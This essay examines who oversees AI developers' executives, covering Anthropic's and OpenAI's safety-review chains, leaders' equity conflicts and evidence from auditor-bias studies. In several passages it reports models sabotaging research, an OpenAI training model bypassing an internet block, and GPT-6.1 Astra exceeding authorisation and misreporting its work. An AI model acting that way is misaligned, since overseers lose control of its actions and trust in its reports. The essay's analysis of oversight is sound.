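# Who checks the leaders of an AI developer: conflicts of interest in internal safety review and independent oversight of executives

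## How a developer decides that a system is safe enough, and who decides

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before it trains, uses or sells a new model, somebody has to judge whether the model could do severe damage, for instance by helping a small group make a biological weapon or by sabotaging the company's own research. The companies largely make that judgement themselves under a safety framework, which is a published policy on how the developer assesses severe risks and decides whether to go ahead. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

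These policies have to cover internal use as well as product launches. Developers use new models internally, often before the public has access, and this carries its own dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, places the near-term risk of sabotage by AI mainly inside the large AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence that staff use to assess them.

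Suppose a company has a new model ready to release. It outperforms its predecessor, customers are waiting, and a rival has just launched something comparable. The company's own testers report that they can no longer rule out one of the dangers listed in its safety framework, but they cannot show that the model poses it either. The person who must decide whether to release the model is also responsible for revenue, raised the money for the training run, and owns part of the company.

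Anthropic had to make a similar judgement in the summer of 2026. One threshold in its policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect capabilities improving at double the earlier pace, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason. The doubling is measured in results, not effort, so one year would bring as much progress as two years at the earlier pace. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double pace would bring a gain of about 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

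In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded on its page of policy updates that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. By August the margin was very thin. The public text of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of its models' risks and the company's decisions about them, put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private text gave a central estimate just under two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private text. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low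 but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

That sequence doesn't prove that anyone slanted the August judgement. A figure slightly under two can honestly be reported as "not yet two", and METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. But the evidence was inconclusive, and the people who made the judgement worked for a company that filed to sell shares to the public on October 26. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei, who must approve every Risk Report, as chief executive and co-founder.

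He therefore has a conflict of interest, a situation in which a person's private stake could sway a judgement they owe to others. A leader has this conflict even if it has never affected a decision, so pointing it out is not an accusation.

The usual remedy is to bring in someone independent, meaning that the people under review do not control that person's appointment, pay, dismissal, access to information or freedom to publish. Claims of independence often cover only some of these. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the body of trustees that can appoint a majority of the company's directors, it described the trustees as independent of management and investors and as holding no equity. The Trust also chose the new member itself. This is good evidence of independence in appointment and financial stake, but a trustee can still depend on management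 for all information about a model.

### Judgements, warnings and personal use

Oversight of an AI company's leaders has three objects, and they call for different evidence.

Leaders' risk judgements are the most visible. To judge whether a leader read the evidence soundly in deciding that a model was safe enough, the overseer needs the test results, the reasoning and any dissenting comments, preferably before the decision takes effect.

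Leaders also receive safety flags, which are warnings from staff, tests or monitoring systems that a model, a decision or a person may be creating a serious risk. The important thing to check is how the leader responded. Finished risk assessments are of little use for this, because a flag that a manager downplayed in a meeting may never have been recorded in them. Anthropic's policy provides for staff reports of non-compliance, with quarterly updates to the board, but many serious warnings involve no breach of the policy.

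Finally, leaders use the systems. A chief executive or a senior engineer may have access to a model that is stronger than anything on sale, with fewer restrictions. Anthropic treats this access as a real danger once AI can automate research. For that stage, it recommends that the whole industry adopt controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO", so that nobody can get round the internal rules on use, but it expressly does not commit to following its industry recommendations alone. Its own plan is to log all critical AI-development activities and have AI search the logs for, among other things, worrying behaviour by human insiders.

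A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. Directors could study every Risk Report without learning what the chief executive typed into an unreleased model. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and even perfect usage logs would not have helped anyone decide whether that was close enough to two.

### Reading the chain of decision off a published policy

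Most of what an outsider can learn about who decides comes from the developer's safety framework. For any one decision, the outsider can list who drafts the assessment, who comments on it, who approves it, who can veto it, and who only hears about it afterwards. Each entry should be a post or a body. Safety frameworks often use phrases like "we will determine", which don't identify either.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy describes how the company prepares and approves its Risk Reports. Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then comment on it and are told to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment as well. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination"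 on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. After approving the report, they share it, their decision and the internal feedback with the board and the LTBT.

As an exception, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report when what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to move forward. This is the argument that a model is dangerous but adds relatively little risk because competitors' systems already pose much of the same danger.

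| | Ordinary Risk Report | Risk Report that relies largely on comparison with competitors | Change to the policy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts or proposes | Internal experts | Internal experts | CEO and RSO |
| Who comments | Staff; usually trusted outsiders | Staff; usually trusted outsiders | LTBT, which the board consults |
| Who approves | CEO and RSO | CEO, RSO, board and LTBT | Board |
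| Who hears afterwards | Board and LTBT | No further body | The public, by the effective date at the latest |

The exception is sensible, since an interested party would first argue that others are just as bad. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison plays a *major* role, so in practice the decision probably falls to the people who draft and approve the report. Elsewhere, the policy requires more analysis at a lower threshold. If Anthropic judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high and justifies going ahead even *partly* by comparison, the report must include an analysis of competitors, the benefits, and the company's own efforts to warn the public. A report could therefore rely openly on competitors' risks to some degree without needing a board vote. A director who wants to test the exception can look for reports that include the competitor analysis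 but have no recorded approval by the board and the Trust, and ask who decided that the comparison played only a minor role.

A diagram can easily obscure the difference between approving a decision and hearing about it afterwards. If a body must approve a decision, nothing happens until it acts, so it can refuse by doing nothing. A body that is only notified learns of a decision already made. To change it, the body has to call a meeting, demand a reversal or, as a last resort, replace people. Anthropic's trustees, for example, act through the directors they elect and cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains from the share-offering papers. All these steps are drastic when staff may already be running the model. The policy requires notice "promptly" but sets no number of days.

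There is still a fair case for notifying the board rather than requiring its approval. Directors are part-time and would be voting on technical documents hundreds of pages long, and a board that approves everything shields the chief executive from blame without adding scrutiny. Keeping the decision with two named people at least makes clear who is answerable. But requiring a vote has some effect even before the vote is held, because executives who need consent have to write down their reasons while it is still easy to stop. Which approach is better seems to depend mostly on whether the board has its own technical help, since without it the board would probably approve whatever it was given.

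Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so many decisions fall between two reports. If the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model in internal use, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model carries significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The next Risk Report must also discuss whether internal deployments that no report would otherwise have covered still look reasonable in retrospect. So in any given week, the five-line procedure may not have been run for a given model. The August report has a section on the company's review before internal deployment. An overseer should ask for the same five entries for that review, because it comes before the Risk Report and is the stage at which refusing approval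 would do the most good.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Under the policy, the RSO has much of the responsibility between reports. This person proposes changes to the policy, approves development and deployment decisions based on the risk assessments, and checks major contracts against the policy. The RSO also oversees the policy's implementation and the resources for it, receives reports that colleagues may have broken it, and makes the judgement calls about what it means.

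Giving all these duties to the RSO has practical benefits, since someone who knows the whole policy can spot a contract that conflicts with it, and staff know whom to ask. But it also means the RSO helps write a rule, interprets it, applies it to a release and then hears any complaint that the release broke it. To address the most obvious difficulty, Anthropic requires that at least one recipient of a complaint about the RSO's own conduct be a board member. It has also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, which will cover whether the company followed the policy's main procedures but not whether its decisions were right.

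It is harder to tell whether the RSO exercises independent judgement or merely signs off on what the chief executive has approved. The RSO is a "designated member of staff". The policy does not specify who appoints this person, who sets the pay, who can end the appointment, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. Both must approve a Risk Report, so a refusal by the RSO ought to stop it. Whether it would do so on the eve of a large launch depends on facts outside the policy, which an overseer can ask about directly. Has an RSO ever refused or attached conditions, and did the board hear of it? Can the chief executive remove the RSO without the board's consent? Does the RSO have other duties, or shares, that would suffer from a delay? If nobody can name a decision that the RSO altered, that is a bad sign, though not a conclusive one, because a good RSO may get changes made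 before the approval stage.

### OpenAI and the other developers

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, decides whether a model is safe enough. Before that decision, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on the model and makes a recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and can halt a release.

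The two companies differ most in how they handle an internal objection to a release. At OpenAI, a group of advisers can recommend against the release, but the chief executive can go ahead anyway. The recommendation still has some value because it leaves a record that a board committee could later request. At Anthropic, the objector is a single officer who, at least on paper, shares in the decision. That officer is easier to pressure than a committee, but harder to overrule than OpenAI's advisers because the procedure requires the officer's approval. The option of a designate is useful when the chief executive is away, but it does little about a conflict of interest. If the chief executive steps aside because of a personal stake, a designate whom he or she chose and can dismiss is not independent in the sense above.

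The same exercise works for the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and two kinds of entry deserve suspicion. One is a council or leadership group with no list of members, since it may consist entirely of people who report to the executive in charge of the launch. The other is a sentence that doesn't state who decides, such as "the model will be released once risks are acceptable". The overseer should record this as "no named decider" and ask the company in writing who decided last time. Some developers also have more than one document, and a promise in one may have no counterpart in another. Anthropic, for example, deals with legal requirements, such as those of the California law SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks.

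### Who can change the rules

A developer's process for making safety decisions can be weakened by changing the policy that sets it out. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). This means the two people the policy constrains most decide which amendments the board considers, while the trustees advise on them but have no vote. Anthropic publishes each new version, with a log of the changes, on or before the day it takes effect.

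The largest change so far took effect on February 24, 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised the public that it would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophe until its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that condition. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safety standards are now in the second group. Its safety roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on and says are not hard commitments.

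Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The total danger depends on several developers, so if the careful one stops while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the strongest models. The company adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, similarly told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a gain in transparency and accountability. The Risk Reports, which earlier versions did not require, support that claim to some extent.

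Critics think the company gave up the only part that mattered. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the old pledge as a brake, and its replacement as a promise to document releases that the pledge could have prevented. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among the moves that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei replied with a list of choices the company had made to its own disadvantage, including a delay to its Mythos model.

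Anthropic still has some duty to delay, so the critics overstate the case a little. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. It also spelled out in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. But neither duty applies in the situation that most people worry about, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

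Anthropic may well be right about whether a lone pause would make the world safer, but that depends on how competitors would respond, which nobody has tested. Even if it is right, its argument shows only that a developer needs room to weigh its own risks against everyone else's, not that the chief executive should do the weighing. Under the old text, an outsider could, at least in principle, compare the safeguards with the promise and identify a breach. Going ahead is now a matter of judgement, and a bad judgement is much harder to demonstrate than a broken promise, so it matters more who decides. Anthropic seems to accept part of this, because it requires the consent of the board and the Trust when the comparison with competitors plays a major role. It could have extended the requirement to every report on a model past one of its thresholds, but did not.

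Smaller amendments can matter as much for a particular decision. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions of the policy. One April version strengthened a check on management by letting the LTBT request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Two other versions changed the threshold for automated research. The first April version clarified that the doubling in the threshold referred to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic said on its updates page that this did not significantly change the substance, while the changelog in version 3.4 mentions "some substantive changes" to fit the original intent. In July, the company added that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Each change ruled out an interpretation under which Anthropic would probably have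 crossed the threshold sooner. The July change took effect a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed.

The company's explanation is reasonable as far as it goes. It wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define, and rules written early in a new field will often be wrong. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found, among other lapses, that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. That may have been good management, but a company that found its own rules inconvenient would do the same, and the two look alike from outside. An overseer can tell them apart only by checking the order of events, which means keeping a dated copy of the policy from the day an assessment begins and asking about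 any definition that changed before the assessment was signed.

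## Finding the conflicts of interest and judging what they do to a decision

Once an overseer knows who drafts, approves and can block a risk assessment, they should find out what each of those people stands to gain or lose from it. They should do this before the decision, because afterwards a private interest will look decisive if things went badly and irrelevant if they went well.

### Listing the conflicts

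The overseer can list the people involved in each step of the decision and ask what happens to each of them if the model goes ahead on schedule, if the company delays it for three months, or if the model later does great harm. The table gives typical answers for a chief executive, a head of safety who holds shares, and a junior evaluator who runs the tests.

| Source of conflict | Chief executive | Head of safety with equity | Junior evaluator |
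|---|---|---|---|
| Equity and share sales | A founder's stake, and an offering price that a delay could lower | Most of a family's wealth in shares that are not yet saleable | A small holding that may still be a house deposit |
| Bonuses | Targets for revenue or growth | Credit for a smooth launch | A rating from a manager with a launch deadline |
| Reporting line | A board that the chief executive may have helped to choose | The chief executive | The head of safety or, worse, the product team |
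| Rivalry with other developers | Public standing that depends on the company's rank | Loss of staff and influence if the company falls behind | The wish to work on the leading model |
| Authorship of the plan under review | Approved the launch plan and the safety framework | Designed the safeguards | Built the test whose result is in doubt |
| Personal loyalty | Co-founders and early investors | The chief executive who offered the job | Colleagues who spent months on the model |
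| Belief that the company must lead | Often the reason for founding it | Often the reason for joining | Often the reason for joining |

An overseer can check for most of the conflicts in the upper rows using share registers, pay contracts and organisation charts, and can see who wrote a plan from its edit history. Loyalty and belief are less well documented, so the overseer has to interview people and read what they have published.

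Equity matters most around a public offering. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for expected offerings, and Anthropic filed for one in October. Insiders usually have to wait some months after an offering before they can sell, so much of the workforce has the same reason to hope for good news during those months. The overseer should therefore ask not only how much equity each person holds, but also when they can first sell it and which safety decisions come before then.

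The belief that one's own company must lead is the hardest conflict of interest to deal with, because it may be correct and people often hold it without any thought of gain. But a leader who holds this belief and also judges how careless the competitors are can justify going ahead at almost any level of risk. One check is to ask the leader to write down, before the tests begin, what result would stop the launch.

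Some interests favour delay. A safety team may get more staff when it raises an alarm, and a researcher who has spent years predicting a danger would like to have been right. These interests should also be listed, partly because they are real and partly because executives are unlikely to cooperate if only their own faults are examined.

### How much risk a leader would accept

A list of conflicts doesn't show how much they could affect a decision. In an invented example, a company is worth $900 billion, and delaying its new model would cost 0.5% of that, or $4.5 billion. A disaster would make the company worthless and cost society $10 trillion. The chief executive cares only about money and can lose no more than the value of their shares.

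Let *p* be the probability that a delay averts the disaster, and *s* the fraction of the company that the chief executive owns. In billions of dollars, delay costs the chief executive *s* × 4.5 and saves, on average, *p* × *s* × 900. The chief executive therefore gains from delay when

*p* × *s* × 900 > *s* × 4.5, which means *p* > 4.5 / 900 = 0.5%.

For society, delay is worthwhile when *p* × 10,000 > 4.5, or *p* > 0.045%. The chief executive therefore accepts about eleven times as much risk as is worthwhile for society. Suppose the probability is 0.2%. Delay would save society $20 billion on average, at a cost of $4.5 billion. A chief executive who owns 2% of the company would launch, because delaying would mean giving up $90 million to avoid an expected loss of $36 million.

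The size of the stake, *s*, is on both sides and cancels out. A founder with $90 billion in shares and an engineer with $900,000 have the same threshold, because a larger stake raises the losses from delay and from disaster in the same proportion. The gap exists because neither can lose more than their shares, while everyone else can lose much more.

A disaster could also ruin real leaders' reputations, weigh on their consciences and endanger them and their families. Suppose the chief executive with 2% of the company, worth $18 billion, would pay another $18 billion to avoid these personal losses. The threshold falls to $90 million divided by $36 billion, or 0.25%, and now depends on the size of the stake. If the chief executive sells nine-tenths of the shares but would still pay $18 billion to avoid the personal losses, delay costs only $9 million and the threshold drops to about 0.045%,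 the same as society's. In this example, the two thresholds meet only when the personal losses count for about ten times as much as the shares.

Other facts push the threshold up. If the chief executive can sell everything before half of the risk has passed, a disaster threatens only half as much of the stake, and the threshold doubles to 1%. The junior evaluator's threshold may be even higher. A delay costs the evaluator $4,500 on $900,000 in shares. If the evaluator also expects to lose a $45,000 bonus for holding up the launch, the threshold is $49,500 divided by $900,000, or 5.5%. The fixed bonus therefore distorts this person's judgement far more than the shares do, and is much easier to remove.

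The belief that the company should lead also changes the calculation for society. If delay let a careless rival get ahead and raised the probability of disaster by 0.2 percentage points, society would lose another $20 billion on average, and delay would be worthwhile only if the risk of disaster from launching now were above 0.245%. That is a legitimate reason to launch, but the 0.2 figure is a guess by someone with an interest in the answer.

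Few leaders do calculations like these, and few would knowingly impose a risk on everyone else to protect a share price. The conflict is more likely to alter their estimate of *p*, so that they believe the risk is 0.02% when a disinterested person would have said 0.2%.

### How conflicts bias honest people

Most of the evidence on how conflicts of interest affect decisions comes from other professions. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) argued that company auditors can reach the wrong answer even when they are trying to be fair, because the companies they examine hire them, pay them and can dismiss them, which biases their judgement. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, called the process "moral seduction", because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict has compromised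 them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether a conflict of interest biases judgment, using 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read the same five deliberately ambiguous accounting problems. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 27. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards the company, but not by enough to rule out chance.

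Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the treatment was very weak. The auditors had no real client, no money at stake and nobody to answer to, and the consent form was even titled "Auditor independence and bias". In later experiments by the same researchers, people who had argued one side's case seem to have believed their own biased valuations. They gave biased valuations in private reports too, although they could earn money by matching a neutral panel.

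Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed similar experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of students read the same file on a real lawsuit over a road accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000, and guessed what the judge had awarded. When students knew before reading which side they would represent, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. The bias apparently arose mainly while they were reading. A developer could have some evaluators interpret test results before they know which model produced them or when it is due for release.

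Strong pressure on a reviewer can backfire. The Smith School of Business describes a study in which highly experienced auditors dealt with a client in merger talks. In some cases the client only hinted at what it wanted, while in others it demanded that the auditor waive corrections and tied the auditor's future work to the outcome. Newswise reports that the explicit demands led to smaller corrections, but auditors who felt the pressure was too intense pushed back and proposed larger ones. A chief executive who openly orders a safety team to approve a model may therefore do less damage than one who just mentions the launch date at every meeting. An overseer who asks staff only about direct orders would miss this indirect pressure.

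These experiments don't show how biased a particular AI developer is. The bias could be larger than among accountants, who have detailed rules, because judging whether a model could accelerate AI research leaves much more room for interpretation. It could also be smaller, because many safety researchers joined their companies out of fear of the technology, and a disaster could hurt them too.

#### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

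A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much stronger evidence that incentives matter, because an independent team could measure the plants' actual emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 industrial plants. Each plant had to commission a yearly emissions audit, and it chose and paid the auditor itself. Control plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper set of measurements usually cost, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

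The researchers randomly put about half the plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

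Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. For airborne particles, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants breaking the standard when 59% did. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

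How much of this applies to AI depends on whether anyone can repeat the measurement. Another team can rerun a test of a model's hacking skills, much as the engineers took a second water sample, but nobody can do the same for a judgement that the overall risk of catastrophe is low. The plants also faced penalties, up to the loss of their electricity supply, which gave them a reason to clean up once the audits became accurate. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

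Under the old system, the false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than an honest-looking spread. An overseer can look for the same pattern. A single estimate just below a threshold, such as Anthropic's August figure for the speed-up of AI research, proves very little. But a developer whose estimates repeatedly land just on the permissive side, across different models and dangers, would need to explain why.

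### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the same problem in a company that builds a dangerous product and helps to certify it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees check parts of a new aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers, but they had a duty to represent the FAA.

According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), Boeing was under pressure to catch up with the Airbus A320neo. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The MAX had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the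 result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing employees with a duty to represent the FAA knew of this and did not report it to the agency. Two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, also reported signs of undue pressure on these employees. But unconscious bias doesn't explain everything. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

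The comparison with Boeing could understate or overstate the risk at AI developers. Boeing had decades of engineering standards and a regulator that could ground its planes, so AI developers' internal reviews face weaker checks than Boeing's did. But people study the MAX because it crashed, and company employees had also helped to certify many aircraft that proved safe, so the case shows how self-certification can fail without showing how often it does. At little cost, a board can run the same survey anonymously among its evaluators every year and treat a rise in perceived pressure before a launch as a warning.

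### Why review inside the company is still valuable

Outsiders could not easily replace internal reviewers. The people who trained a model know which tests it may have seen before, which results looked odd and which safeguards were rushed. They can examine versions that are never released. They can also respond to an incident as it happens, which an outside body that reads quarterly reports cannot do. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in training bypassed a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

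Internal reviewers can also be more accurate than colleagues who deal with customers. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang (2011), which found that within one credit-rating agency, an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. This suggests that reviewers' independence from sales matters, as well as their independence from the company.

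Internal reviewers don't always say yes. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 for further safety tests, its second delay that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). In August 2026, internal tests of GPT-6 Astra could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic insisted at the time that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing for public offerings, so this shared commercial motive can't by itself explain why one of them paused.

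#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent example came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a more autonomous model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and it misreported what it had done more often than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI shelved the model even though it was less likely to give up on hard tasks, an improvement customers would have noticed.

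OpenAI also shelved the model at a bad time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day and that OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. The decision is evidence against the claim that internal review at an AI company never stops a launch.

But the decision was easier than it looks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. OpenAI therefore gave up an upgrade rather than its only current product, and it kept the underlying model for further training. The faults would also have hurt customers directly, since a business doesn't want an agent that uses tools without permission and then gives a false account of its work. Safety and profit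 favored roughly the same choice, unlike in the invented example above, where they conflicted.

OpenAI was also under close scrutiny. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI may have made the same decision without this pressure, but we can't tell from this case.

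Rai, Mint and Asianet Newsable all report Jain's reasons but not who made the decision. The case is strong evidence that OpenAI's reviewers have real power if the safety staff objected and the chief executive wanted to launch, but weak evidence if the chief executive had already lost interest in the model. A member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could find out by asking for the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the date each person took a position.

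Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which leaves open how it treats models that stay inside the company. OpenAI says it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block the internal use of Astra and similar models, so the same member should ask how often that evaluation has blocked one. A refusal would be most convincing if customers would love the model, its dangers fell on people who don't use it, and nobody outside the company was watching. The August delay over hacking abilities comes closer to this than the September case, because the likely victims included people who had never used the model, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about four weeks later.

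### Disclosure and its side effects

The easiest remedy is for leaders to declare their interests. Companies going public have to disclose much of this anyway, and overseers can't deal with conflicts they don't know about. But people often respond badly to the information.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published the best-known experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest in 2005, and Cain gives the full data in his dissertation. Some of the 147 student participants examined jars of coins closely and advised others, who saw the jars only briefly from a distance and had to estimate their value. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was too high suggested an average of $20.16 if the conflict stayed secret and $24.16 if a note disclosed it.

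The students who received the advice discounted it somewhat more after disclosure, but not nearly enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. Cain suggests that disclosure may lead advisers to exaggerate more, both to offset the scepticism they expect and because they feel less guilty once the other person has been warned.

The jars were a somewhat poor test, since most participants underestimated them and inflated advice sometimes led people closer to the truth. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore used house selling prices, about which advisers had better information, and found a similar result. When Sah repeated the main house-price study in 2019, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. She found little or no effect on the estimates of the people they advised, but when she pooled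 her results with the original data, those people were financially worse off.

Other experiments by the same researcher, however, found that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers think their profession puts clients first, and increase it where they think everyone looks after themselves (Sah, 2019, *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*). Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the more encouraging laboratory results, arguing that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect, and still warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse.

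A board reading a risk assessment is somewhat like a medical peer reviewer, an expert who judges technical work by people with declared interests. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 838 reviewers of 1,480 manuscripts at an emergency medicine journal. Reviewers who saw the authors' declarations assessed the manuscripts no differently from those who did not. Directors who receive declarations with a risk assessment may well read them without changing their judgement.

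Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers had a private reason to recommend the worse one. Their bad advice was followed by 52% of people when they hid that reason and 81% when they disclosed it, although disclosure made people trust the advice less. Refusing had become awkward because it implied that the adviser was corrupt. A director who likes the chief executive faces much the same awkwardness in rejecting a proposal after the executive has disclosed an interest in it.

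The pressure fell when the information came privately from someone other than the adviser, when people had time to think, and when they chose out of the adviser's sight. A board can copy these conditions by having the company secretary report the conflicts instead of the chief executive, waiting a few days, and then voting without the chief executive in the room. Directors also need an unconflicted second opinion at the same time as the company's own assessment, because people find it hard to correct for bias when they have nothing to compare the advice with.

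### Recusal, divestment, deferred pay and reporting lines

Recusal means a person with a conflict steps out of the decision. It removes the biased judgement, so others don't have to correct for it, and it suits decisions about one leader, such as a complaint about their conduct. It is harder to use for ordinary releases. If nearly everyone senior owns shares, almost no senior insider is free of the conflict, and a chief executive who sat out every release could not properly run the company. A workable compromise is for the leader to supply facts and answer questions but leave the final judgement on risk to others.

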